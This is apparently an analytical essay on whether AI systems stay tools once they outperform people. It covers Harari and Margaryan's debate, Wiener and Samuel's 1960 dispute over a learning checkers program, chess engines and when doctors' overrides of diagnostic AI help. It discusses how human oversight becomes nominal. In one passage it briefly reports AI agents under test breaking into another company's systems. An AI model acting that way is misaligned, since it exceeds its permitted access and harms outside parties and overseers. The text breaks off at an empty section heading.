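# Are AI systems still mere tools once they outperform people at every important task?

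## What the tool claim says and what would test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write software, solve research-level problems in mathematics and carry out long series of actions on a computer without a person approving each one. Many writers hold the tool claim, which is that such a system, however capable, remains an instrument of the people who use it, as a calculator or a car does. Critics answer that the comparison fails once a machine chooses its own actions, and that it would fail completely if machines did every important task better than people, including planning and checking, because people would then control the machines in name only. Whether the tool claim is true affects, for instance, who should pay when a system does damage and whether requiring a person to approve a machine's output protects anyone.

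The historian Yuval Noah Harari, a prominent critic of the tool claim, said on The Daily Show that "AI is not a tool, it is an agent." A printing press cannot write books or decide which ones to print, he told a Wall Street Journal event in London, and an atomic bomb cannot pick its target or invent its successor. Infobae's *El mayor experimento social de la historia* (2025) reports his view that an AI weapon can do both. At Davos in January 2026 he called AI "a knife that can decide by itself" whether to cut salad or commit murder. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he also describes Vortigern, the king of the Britons who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight his enemies and lost his country to them. Harari said leaders understand that a mercenary has a mind of his own but do not see that the same could be true of AI. He acknowledged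 in the same session that for now "we still think better", so part of his case is a forecast.

In *AI is not an agent* (2025), Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School and visiting fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, argues against Harari's Daily Show remark. She sorts talk about AI into three framings: competitor, collaborator and tool. She places Harari's remark under the competitor framing, and rejects the collaborator framing because collaboration needs partners of similar status. She defines an agent as something that acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on itself, and says machines currently do none of this.

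Both camps continued the argument through 2026. The American Spectator's *Dear Globalists, AI Won’t Defeat Christianity* answered the Davos speech by calling AI "an imperfect tool" that depends on people's continued engagement. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, also calls AI a tool, but he does not play down what the machines can do. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Yascha Mounk reminds him that he has argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the breadth of human ability, may already exist. Kaplan still describes the systems as "very general tools" and objects to any wording that credits them with independent goals. Harari, meanwhile, talked more about whether people could understand what AI builds. In November 2026, The Humanist Review published his conversation with Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division,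 as *On the Eve of Abundance*. According to a Romanian news summary, *Distrugerea omenirii de către AI va veni fără a ucide o singură*, Harari suggested in it that AI might build systems of finance, government and science that no group of humans could understand.

Some of this disagreement is about what "agent" means. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) points out that software engineers use "agentic" for programs that pursue goals and operate other programs with some autonomy, whereas philosophers use "agency" to refer to intentions and mental states. Harari mostly relies on the engineers' sense and Margaryan on the philosophers', so each could be right. The engineers' sense is enough for questions of control. In that sense, an agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without approval of each step.

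A machine can be an agent in that sense and still be somebody's tool. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton treat agency as a matter of degree and list seven capacities: representing the surroundings, having goals, attaching expected values to possible actions, deciding, planning, learning from results, and doing all this without outside intervention. A robotic vacuum cleaner has a little of several. A driverless taxi has much more, since it would be useless if the passenger had to specify every turn of the wheel, but the passenger still chooses the destination.

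### Three versions of the claim

"AI is a tool" can be a conceptual claim (a machine cannot have ends of its own), a descriptive claim (people do direct the machines they use) or a normative claim (people ought to direct them). Different evidence bears on each.

*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) states the conceptual version of the tool claim, that agency requires an intention of one's own, a moment of conscious decision and responsibility, and that AI systems get their "intentions" from outside. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from Aristotle, who held that a natural thing has a principle within it that fixes its end, while an artefact, such as a bed, gets its end from its maker. On this view, an AI system is a very complicated artefact, and its designers, its trainers and the firms that deploy it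 impose its ends and keep them in place.

The opposing view is that agency consists in goal-directed behaviour guided by states that work as beliefs and desires. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that a description of the low-level algorithms alone would miss what these systems can do. A critic can reply that talk of beliefs is only a useful shorthand for a mechanism. That dispute is unlikely to end soon, but the question of control may not depend on it. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* itself observes that people impose different ends at different levels of a system, and that these ends can conflict. For example, a model's training may give it one end and its user's request a conflicting one. Every end in the machine would then have come from people, as the conceptual version requires, but the machine could still do something that none of them wanted. Another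 difficulty is that *AI Narrative Breakdown* openly limits its conclusion to the period in which "there is no AGI", so its argument does not cover machines that outperform people.

The descriptive version can be tested by observation, and at present a good deal of evidence supports it. Chai and Railton write that the people who operate today's systems mostly specify the end goals, while the systems form sub-goals and plans. They add "for now" because the idea of an agent doesn't require its goals to come from someone else. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) applies the claim to public offices, where officials use AI for set purposes and keep the moral responsibility themselves. It then lists three facts that call this description into question. A few global providers supply the systems, officials cannot see how the systems reach particular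 outputs, and newer versions can order services from other programs, or even from people outside the office, without going through an official. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor nonetheless think that people will stay in charge.

Josiah Ober and Tasioulas, whom Margaryan draws on, defend the normative version in *Lyceum Project*. They want developers to build "intelligent tools" that help people and communities flourish, and oppose the industry's aim of copying the full range of human intellect. They also propose a qualified right to a human decision, which would bar machines from making some decisions and let people opt out of or appeal others. Holden Karnofsky describes a design with a similar aim, "tool AI", which only computes and displays answers and leaves every action to people.

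A claim about what people ought to do doesn't show that they do it, and if anything presupposes that they might not. Narain Batra's essay *AI is a tool, not an agent* argues that superintelligence under human control could solve problems beyond human comprehension. Its title presents AI's status as a tool as a fact, but its subtitle, "The challenge will be to keep it that way", treats that status as something people must work to preserve. Margaryan likewise writes that AI is a tool and that it "should remain firmly under human control". Ober and Tasioulas are more careful, and warn their own side against complacency. Aristotle tried to justify slavery by positing a class of "natural slaves", and they take the failure of that attempt to show the danger of treating beings with intellects comparable to ours as instruments. If a machine ever were such a being, keeping it as a tool might itself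 be wrong.

### Four tests

The descriptive version needs something that it could fail. Four questions serve, and one can put them to any machine:

- Do people set the ends?
- Can people check the work?
- Can people stop or redirect the machine, and can they afford to?
- Does some person or organisation answer for the result?

A pocket calculator easily passes the test for a mere tool. Its owner chooses the sum, can check the answer on paper or with a rough estimate, and can stop using the calculator without losing anything. If a tax return prepared with it is wrong, the person who signed the return is answerable to the tax office.

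A car also passes, though with more outside help. The driver picks the destination and can brake. Few drivers can inspect a gearbox, but mechanics can, so people still do the checking. Licensing and insurance settle who answers for a crash. The car does worst on whether people can "afford" to give it up. A commuter with no bus route is free to do so only in the sense that nobody would prevent it. Margaryan sees the same danger in AI and warns her own side against growing too dependent on the tools it defends. The driverless taxi does worse than the car on stopping because, as Chai and Railton note, it must sometimes swerve before anybody could consult a human controller.

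The tool side has a practical argument about responsibility that does not depend on any theory of agency. *AI Narrative Breakdown* objects that calling systems independent agents draws attention away from the companies and authorities that program, buy and deploy them. Kaplan argues much the same about the July 2026 incident in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into another company, Hugging Face. He blames a badly designed test and the people who ran it. One can accept this argument and still doubt that those people were in control at the time, because a legal system can assign responsibility after the event whatever anyone was able to do during it.

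The four questions should therefore distinguish effective control from nominal control. People have effective control when their decisions change what happens, in time and in the direction they intend. They have nominal control when they hold the right to decide but their decisions no longer change or improve anything. Antena 3's *Autorul „Sapiens” crede că AI va primi controlul sistemului financiar mondial* reports a military example that Harari gave in an interview with The Economist: people still pull the trigger, but AI increasingly selects the targets. The soldier is a human in the loop, a person who must approve a machine's output before it takes effect. Whether the approval is more than a formality depends on what the soldier can find out in the time available.

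### From one task to every task

A machine's ability to beat people at some task is almost no evidence about whether it is a tool. People build tools because the tools do something better than they can. Colossus, the British codebreaking computer of the Second World War, did its job faster than any human could, but people still chose which messages to attack, judged what the decoded text meant and decided what to do about it.

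Supposing that machines are better than people at every important task differs from the Colossus case, because the things that people kept for themselves there are tasks too. Managers can be good or bad at choosing which project best serves an aim, auditors check work for a living, and some supervisors are better than others at noticing early that a process is going wrong. If machines are better at every important task, they are better at these. A person who overrules the machine will then, on average, get less of what they wanted, and a person who approves its output will seldom catch an error that another machine would have missed. People may still direct the machine, but on the ground of authority, the recognised right to decide, and no longer on the ground of competence as well.

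This does not refute the tool claim. People often have authority over others who are more competent than they are. Patients instruct surgeons and shareholders dismiss executives, though they could not do the work themselves. This works tolerably well because patients can get a second opinion and shareholders can hire an auditor. But if AI systems outperform people at every important task, the best second opinions and audits also come from machines, so the person in charge has to rely on machines to find out whether machines are reliable. This argument against the tool claim has a gap, however, because a checker who is worse overall may still catch a better one's mistakes, provided the two tend to make different mistakes. How often that happens needs to be measured.

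The moderator at Davos, the neuroscientist Irene Tracey, raised a simpler objection to Harari, that people still watch the Olympics even though cheetahs and machines are faster than the best sprinters. Harari replied by asking whether an investor would follow a financial adviser with a life story or an AI that has none but gives better advice. His reply seems right within its limits. People may value a human performance for its own sake, but those who hire a supervisor are usually paying for the result.

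The outperformance condition supposes that machines do every important task better than people, which is more demanding than two existing definitions. OpenAI's charter, which Shannon Vallor quotes in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Systems could meet that definition without outperforming people at supervision. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires AI to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This covers managers, auditors and judges, but not the top tenth of each profession or most manual work.

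Whether AI outperforms people also depends on which people it is compared with. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that an AI agent should be compared with a person who has the best AI tools, so "human level" keeps rising. An agent that made pictures in 2022 would have been far better than an artist of 2015, but perhaps barely better than an artist of 2022 with an image generator. She grants that the agent has some advantages, including that it can fit each step to the final goal and loses no time passing work back and forth. The lost time matters in fast exchanges, but much less in a large decision made once, where using a calculator takes a few seconds out of several weeks. If Grace is right, outperforming people at every important task could be harder than a comparison with an unaided person would suggest, and hardest for the big, slow decisions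 where human direction matters most.

Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the list of tasks itself. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio defines superhuman AI as a system that outperforms humans on "a vast array of tasks", and she asks whether everything a human being does is a task. Playing with one's child is intelligent behaviour, and a parent who treats it as a search for the most efficient solution is doing it wrong. She thinks OpenAI's definition hides the rest of human intelligence by counting only what the market pays for. When she put a version of this objection to Bengio at a conference in 2023, he asked whether she didn't think her brain was a machine. His question barely addressed her objection, since she allows that the brain may compute and denies only that computing efficient outputs is all there is to being human.

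Her objection is stronger against the word "superhuman" than against the argument about supervision. That argument doesn't require the machine to feel or to understand itself; a system with no inner life could still draw up better plans than its supervisor and find more of the mistakes in them. She has a stronger case about setting ends. Working out which policy will best reduce poverty is a task with better and worse answers, but deciding how much one cares about poverty compared with other things may not be. It is hard to see what it would mean for a machine to outperform a voter at having that voter's own concerns. People could therefore keep the choice of final ends even if the condition held. They would do so under some pressure, because a person's concerns depend partly on what that person reads and hears, and Harari expects that most of the words in people's minds will soon come from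 machines.

As of late 2026, AI systems do not outperform people at every important task, although some measures have risen very fast. In July 2025 the best system solved about 5 per cent of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 exceptionally hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The evaluation group METR tracks time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In May 2026 its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50 per cent success rate. METR considers anything above 16 hours beyond what its tasks can reliably measure. Agents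 have done less well on open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, from July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions of unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. When OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" that September, more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours had still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In both cases people chose what to investigate, and in the first they also judged the results.

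## Game-playing programs: Wiener and Samuel in 1960, and chess since

Some of the first machines to beat their own makers did so at board games. In May 1960, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), warned in the journal Science that people could lose effective control of such machines. His main example was a checkers program that learns. Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the best-known program of this kind, replied in the same journal that September that a machine has no will and does only what people have instructed it to do.

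### How the checkers program learned

Samuel described his program in the IBM Journal in July 1959. It ran on an IBM 704 computer and usually took about 30 seconds per move. It listed its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those, and so on, normally at least three moves deep and never more than 20. Samuel estimated that following every line to the end of the game would take 10^21 centuries, so the program gave a score to each position where it stopped. It then worked backwards from these scores, assuming that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the machine, and made the move with the best result.

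To score a position, the program multiplied each feature of the board by a weight and added up the results. Each feature was a number that compared the two sides in some respect. Samuel fixed one feature, the advantage in pieces, so that the program could not alter it. The program used 16 other features at a time, from a list of 38 that he supplied, and set their weights itself, including whether each feature counted for or against a position.

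Samuel's program learned by playing against itself, as two players he called Alpha and Beta. Each time Alpha moved, the program compared the score it had given the position one turn earlier with the score it now got by looking ahead. If the new score was higher, Alpha gave more weight to the features that had counted in the position's favour, and if it was lower, Alpha gave them less. Beta kept the same weights for a whole game, and took over Alpha's if Alpha won. Alpha received a black mark for each loss. After three black marks, the program usually set Alpha's leading weight to zero, to move it away from weights that small adjustments could not improve.

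An example with two features and invented numbers separates what the programmer decided from what he did not. Let the score be

score = 4 × (piece advantage) + w × (back-row advantage)

where the back-row advantage is the number of extra men that the machine has kept on its own back row. The programmer fixes the 4. He believes that guarding the back row is good and starts w at +2. The machine must choose between a position with level pieces and three extra men at home, which scores 4 × 0 + 2 × 3 = 6, and a position with an extra piece but no extra men at home, which scores 4 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 4. It goes for the men at home. Suppose that such positions keep turning out worse than their score, so that a 6 looks like a 2 one turn later. The program lowers w each time, and after some games w stands at −1. The same choice now comes out at −3 against 4, and the machine takes the piece.

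The programmer supplied the aim, the feature and the rule for changing w, but not the value that w reached, and he had expected the opposite sign. He could still have reversed the machine's whole play by changing the sign he controlled, that of the piece advantage. Samuel pointed out that with this change his program would play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and that learning would only make it better at losing them.

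Samuel's tests produced something close to the invented case. After 13 or 14 games of his second series, the program's results showed that he had started many of the features with the wrong sign. In the first series, at least 20 features held the largest weight at some point in 28 games, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed. He identified several causes of this instability and rewrote parts of the program. Alpha then won 18 of the next series' first 28 games, lost four and drew six. Samuel could not predict the weights, but he could read them, diagnose problems and return the program to an earlier state by hand.

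Samuel also reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better than the person who wrote its program. His detailed tests were less impressive. Fairly good amateurs who played the machine midway through the first series called it "tricky but beatable", and after 28 games it still could not win an endgame with two kings against one in a double corner. In 1962 the program won a game against Robert Nealey, a strong American player. But five years later, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel wrote that a much improved version still could not outplay checkers masters. Outplaying Samuel was easier than outplaying a master, but it matters more for the question of control, because he could not have written into the program a skill he did not have.

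### Wiener's warnings

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the view that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He thought people inferred from this view that a machine must always remain open to human interference. His counterexample was checkers programs that learned as they played and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. In his view, these programs thereby escaped "completely effective" control by the people who had made them.

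Wiener argued that a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did it, even if people can in principle eventually understand any machine they build. Human criticism would then come too late to matter. He compared this to a driver who sees the wall too late to brake. To prevent a disaster, he argued, people's understanding of the machine would have to keep pace with its performance.

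This is correct but incomplete, because slowness alone does not make people lose control. People can often govern fast processes by setting limits in advance. A fuse, for example, cuts off a current faster than any electrician could, at a limit somebody chose beforehand. But such limits cover only the failures people foresee, and Wiener worried chiefly about learning machines because they develop unforeseen strategies. His argument also requires that the damage be hard to undo. When Samuel's program went wrong, he lost some computer time, and criticism a week later was still useful.

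Wiener's argument about stopping a machine is stronger. He wrote that control depends on feedback, so the ability to change a machine's course is little use to people who can't tell that they should. He compared them to patients with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because they cannot feel where their limbs are. His other example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. The owner is able to understand everything in the factory and has months in which to stop it.

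A monthly stock report would have caught the factory's problem in time, so the story supports better monitoring but doesn't prove that control is impossible. Monitoring is harder when recognising a mistake takes as much skill as avoiding it. A strong chess program may give up a rook for an advantage that appears 15 moves later. A weak player told to switch the program off when it blunders would do so when it gave up the rook, and would probably leave it running through a real error that looked sensible.

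Wiener also compared the machine to a slave. An owner wants a slave to be intelligent enough to help and also subservient, but Wiener argued that complete intelligence and complete subservience "do not go together". He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated the actions of duller Roman masters. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Greek slave had wishes of his own, and a checkers program has none that would lead it to deceive its owner. Some of the argument still applies to a helper without wishes, because anyone who asks for intelligent help leaves some choice of means to the helper, and the more the helper chooses, the less the master's orders determine. Even so, a chess engine may choose every move and still perfectly serve its owner's wish to win. It seems that a machine can be intelligent about means and subservient about ends as long as somebody can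 state the end exactly.

Wiener saw that much of the trouble lay here. He wrote that people who start a process they cannot interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is what they really want and not "a colorful imitation of it". He also thought that the brain would remain better than the machine at some level of reasoning for a long time, though that level might keep rising.

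### Samuel's refutation

Samuel's reply, subtitled "A Refutation", appeared on 16 September 1960. In the passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he reasserted the claim that Wiener had rejected, writing that apart from the odd malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions that it derives from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel argued that anyone who believes otherwise must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and people's actions are as mechanical as the machine's.

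Samuel did not change his mind. In the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments on Wiener's work drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later warnings as an "almost paranoid obsession" and accused those who shared them of blaming the computer for human failings. He preferred a paper from the early 1950s in which Wiener held that machines threaten people only as an embodiment of human stupidity, not through any independent will. Samuel noted that Wiener had based this view on the computer's inferiority to the brain, and that this inferiority was shrinking fast, but he thought the conclusion "still valid". His position was consistent because his own reason was that machines have no will, and better hardware would not change that.

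Others at the time said much the same about tools in general. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a magazine feature that also included an interview with Wiener, the computer scientist Robert Fano compared the computer to a knife, which is dangerous in irresponsible hands but nobody would think of banning. Harari reverses the comparison by describing a knife that decides for itself.

How far Samuel's position holds for behaviour that a machine has learned depends on what "put in" means. If it means "caused", the position is true of his program, because every weight followed from his code, his list of features and the games played. But the same is true of any process that follows rules, including ones that nobody can predict or steer, so it gives no assurance about control. If it means "foreseen", the position is false. In Samuel's own tests, many of the weights ended up with the opposite sign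 to the one he had given them. He allowed only for magic or a mechanical human will, and overlooked the ordinary possibility that a long enough calculation can surprise the person who set it up, whatever is true of the human will.

Samuel's point about intentions holds up best. Wiener says in *God and Golem, Inc.* that a system learns when it adjusts its method to do better by some criterion of merit. In the checkers program, Samuel set the criterion and it stayed fixed, while the method changed with every game. Both men could accept that description. In the same book, Wiener compares the programmer to a creator playing a game against his own creature. He concluded that the creator may lose, whereas Samuel concluded that the machine's aims are human aims.

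Samuel also seems not to have noticed that a derived intention can harm the person who gave the original order. "Keep making bottles during a slump" is properly derived from "make as many bottles as possible", and it ruins the man who gave that order. Samuel's premise therefore bears on who is responsible for a machine, not on whether anyone can direct it while it runs.

Samuel's program was also unusually easy to inspect. Each of its weights belonged to a feature that he had defined, so he could look up how each feature currently counted in its choice of moves. In 1959 he distinguished this approach, a highly organised system built for one task, from training a randomly connected network by reward and punishment. He expected the network approach to lead eventually to general-purpose learning machines, but chose the other because it was practical at the time. Today's leading AI systems descend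 from the network approach. Their billions of weights aren't tied to features that people have defined, which is part of what some writers mean when they say that these systems are grown and not crafted. People still choose the training criterion, but finding out which subsidiary aims a system has derived from it is now a research problem.

Landgrebe and Smith (2023) defend a version of Samuel's premise on different grounds in *Why machines do not understand*. They argue that machines will never have a will or consciousness, because a computer can emulate only what somebody can model mathematically, and nobody can model these. Many philosophers of mind would dispute that no such model is possible. But suppose Landgrebe and Smith are right. The checkers program had no will either, yet it reached weights that Samuel did not expect and played better than he did. Wiener's points about time and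 about knowing when to stop a machine apply to it unchanged.

### A weaker master and a stronger servant

Wiener's Roman and Greek could at least talk to each other. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, considers a much wider gap by imagining that ants had somehow got people to serve them. He sets aside how the ants did this, along with the usual worry that the servant might disobey, and assumes that the people do what the ants would want, by the ants' own concepts. He then writes seven short "memoirs" by ant-aligned humans, each under a different arrangement, and asks whether the ants could call any of these arrangements a success.

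In the opening memoir, people do only jobs that ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. When a disease starts killing the colonies, the people have no medicine because they never studied anything. If the ants instead reward people for killing anteaters, the people farm anteaters and release them next to the colonies to spear them, sometimes too late. Three of the arrangements let people study freely but restrict how they use their knowledge. The first allows them only their old tasks, the second lets them only tell the ants things, and the third allows only actions that an ant could recognise. Under the third, a person may steer an infected ant away from the colony but may not use an antifungal, and the colonies die.

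The remaining two are more generous. In one, people treat the ant hill as sacred but may change anything else, so they fill planet after planet with laboratories to protect the ants, which stay on Earth and know nothing about it. In the other, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what ants would want if they understood what people understand. The council concludes that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, since ants that could understand it would no longer be ants like these.

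The ants can therefore stay in charge only by wasting most of what people could do for them, because using people's abilities means leaving the real decisions to people. This extends Wiener's point about intelligence and subservience without assuming that the servant wants to rebel. It also answers Samuel on his own terms, because every intention behind the Council's spaceships derives, by some chain of interpretation, from what ants want.

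How far this applies to people and AI depends on whether the gap between them resembles the one between ants and people. Ants cannot be told about infectious disease at all, whereas people have language, can ask for explanations and can pass on what they learn. Conitzer considers the possibility that superintelligent AI would end up only somewhat beyond what a talented person could reach through a lifetime of study, in which case people could still usefully weigh in on its decisions. He sees no good reason to be confident of this, and notes that quantum physics still strains human understanding after a century. Still, whoever is in charge often does not need to understand how a result is achieved. A patient who knows nothing about antibiotics can ask to be cured and can tell whether he feels better. A weaker party seems able to direct a stronger one when it can state the result it wants and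 recognise that result when it arrives, and chess meets both conditions about as well as any task can.

### Chess after the machines won

In 1960, Wiener's friends in the field expected a program to play master chess within 10 to 25 years. Belle, a machine from Bell Laboratories, earned a US master rating in 1983, near the end of that range. In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. Chess engines have since become far stronger than the best human players.

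The rating system of the physicist Arpad Elo gives a way to express the distance. It predicts a player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where D is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. Equal players have D = 0 and an expected score of ½. At a gap of 400 points the weaker player expects 1/11, or about 9 per cent. At 800 points the exponent is 2, so the expected score is 1/(1 + 100) = 1/101, or about 1 per cent. That is one point in a hundred games, for instance two draws and 98 losses.

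The best human chess players have ratings a little above 2800, and the best engines have ratings of around 3600 on lists that computer-chess enthusiasts maintain. The gap of about 800 points is only a rough guide, because a rating measures results against others in the same pool. People get their ratings by playing other people, and engines get theirs by playing other engines on particular hardware and at particular speeds. Few serious games connect the two pools, so although nobody doubts that the engine would win a match, the ratings can't be used to predict the margin precisely.

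For some years a person and an engine together were better than either alone. In 1998 Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León with each man consulting a computer, and the match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten him 4–0 a month earlier in rapid games without machines. The engines presumably prevented the tactical mistakes that had let Kasparov win. In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs using three computers, won it ahead of grandmasters who also had machines. They were skilled at deciding which positions to give each program and what to do when the programs disagreed. Kasparov later concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good method could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse method.

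This result supported the hope that people would keep a role by managing the machines, but that hope looks much less plausible now. As engines improved, their human partners had fewer moves to correct, and a player who overrules a much stronger engine on his own judgement now usually makes the team play worse.

The human-engine team survives mainly in correspondence chess, where the International Correspondence Chess Federation permits engines and players have days for each move. Both sides let strong programs analyse for hours or days. In recent finals of the federation's world championship, roughly nine in ten games or more have been drawn, and a clerical error in sending a move can decide one of the few others. The players still choose openings that keep some winning chances alive, and direct computing time to lines that the engine discarded early. They also watch for fortresses, positions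 that an engine may score as winning although neither side can make progress.

It is hard to tell how much these contributions help. Chess is probably a draw when both sides play well, so one would expect a very high draw rate whether the human partners add a little or nothing. To find out, somebody would have to enter unattended engines with the same hardware and thinking time, and play enough games for a small difference to show among so many draws. One can safely say only that the human contribution has become small enough to be hard to detect.

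Yet nobody lost control of anything when engines overtook people at chess. The rules are fixed and complete, and checkmate is exactly what the player wants, so the purpose put into the machine matches its owner's. The engine also outputs only moves. A few lines of code can reject an illegal move, and no sequence of legal ones gains the engine money, allies or a longer run on the computer. Nothing outside the game depends on the outcome, so a player who distrusts an engine can switch it off and lose at most the game. If he uses it to cheat, the organisers punish him rather than the engine.

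By the four tests, a chess engine that no human can beat is still a tool, about as clearly as a pocket calculator is. It does worst on the checking test, because even a grandmaster often needs another engine to judge its moves, but this matters little when everyone can recognise the result of a game.

Wiener thought it quite likely that governments would use learning machines to control the launch of nuclear weapons. Such a machine could learn by the same method as a checkers program, but its programmers would have to train it on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. He warned that if the rules for winning those games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might pursue a win on points even if the country did not survive.

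## Medical diagnosis: what a doctor's check adds when the machine is more accurate

Most diagnostic AI suggests a diagnosis, which a doctor then accepts or rejects. Hospitals count on doctors' ability to overrule the AI to protect patients, although a chess player who overrules a much stronger engine usually makes the result worse. The American Medical Association wants to keep this arrangement. Its chief executive, John Whyte, says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that for now "physicians have to be in the loop". How much this helps patients depends on what happens when the doctor and the machine disagree.

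### When an override helps

Take a question with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has pneumonia. Suppose that the machine is right about 90 per cent of patients and the doctor about 75 per cent. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a case that misleads one is no more likely than any other to mislead the other. Only the machine is right in 0.90 × 0.25 = 22.5 per cent of cases, and only the doctor is right in 0.10 × 0.75 = 7.5 per cent. They therefore disagree about 30 per cent of patients, and the machine is right in three quarters of those disagreements. If the machine improves to 99 per cent, it is right in 33 disagreements for every one that the doctor wins. For 10,000 patients the numbers are:

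| | Machine right 90% of the time | Machine right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 6,750 | 7,425 |
| Only the machine right | 2,250 | 2,475 |
| Only the doctor right | 750 | 75 |
| Both wrong | 250 | 25 |

An override gains a correct answer if the doctor is right and loses one if the machine is. Overriding therefore helps only if more than half of the overrides are correct. If the doctor overrides a share s of all cases, and a share q of those overrides are correct, then

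change in accuracy = s × (2q − 1)

A doctor who overrides the 90 per cent accurate machine in a random third of their disagreements overrides it in 10 per cent of all cases (s = 0.10) and is right in a quarter of those (q = 0.25). Accuracy falls by 5 percentage points, to 85 per cent. If the doctor overrode the machine in every disagreement where the doctor was right, and in no others, accuracy would rise to 97.5 per cent. With the 99 per cent accurate machine, overriding this way would add only 0.75 percentage points.

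Doctors know some conditions much better than others. If the doctor's and the machine's errors are independent, an override is more likely right than wrong exactly when the doctor is more accurate than the machine for that kind of patient. A doctor might diagnose a condition correctly 95 per cent of the time. If the machine is right about it 90 per cent of the time, the doctor is right in about two of every three disagreements. If the machine is right 99 per cent of the time, the doctor is wrong in about five of every six, so the same overrides do harm on balance.

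The rule treats all errors as equally bad. If missing a cancer is far worse than ordering a needless biopsy, a doctor who overrides the machine only towards caution can do good even if fewer than half of the overrides are correct. When there are more than two possible diagnoses, an override can also replace one wrong answer with another, so correct overrides only have to outnumber those that discard a right answer. Assuming that the doctor and the machine make mistakes independently probably overstates what the doctor adds. If the same patients tend to mislead both, the doctor catches fewer of the machine's errors and is right in a smaller share of their disagreements.

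### The studies up to 2024

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference works, and half could also use OpenAI's GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from marked the candidate diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 on its own scored 92 per cent.

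This is weaker evidence against human approval than it may seem, because the doctors were not approving the chatbot's diagnoses. They consulted it however they liked, and 16 of the 25 doctors with access normally used such tools less than once a month, if at all. The researchers had refined the prompt they used when GPT-4 worked alone. The doctors may have asked poor questions or rejected good answers. The trial did not test these explanations, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning.

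In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), the economist David Autor and Google's James Manyika describe a study in which Agarwal and colleagues at MIT gave radiologists an AI tool's predictions. The tool did better than two thirds of the radiologists, yet access to it did not raise their performance on average. The radiologists had useful knowledge but used it in the wrong cases, often overriding the tool when it was confident and giving up better judgements of their own when it was uncertain.

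Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments on people working with AI, in medicine and other fields. According to the summary in epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), combining the two improved results when the people were better than the model, but produced worse results than the model alone when the model was better. The combination could still beat people working without AI, so a hospital could truthfully report that AI had helped its doctors even if the AI would have done better without them.

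### The trials of 2025 and 2026

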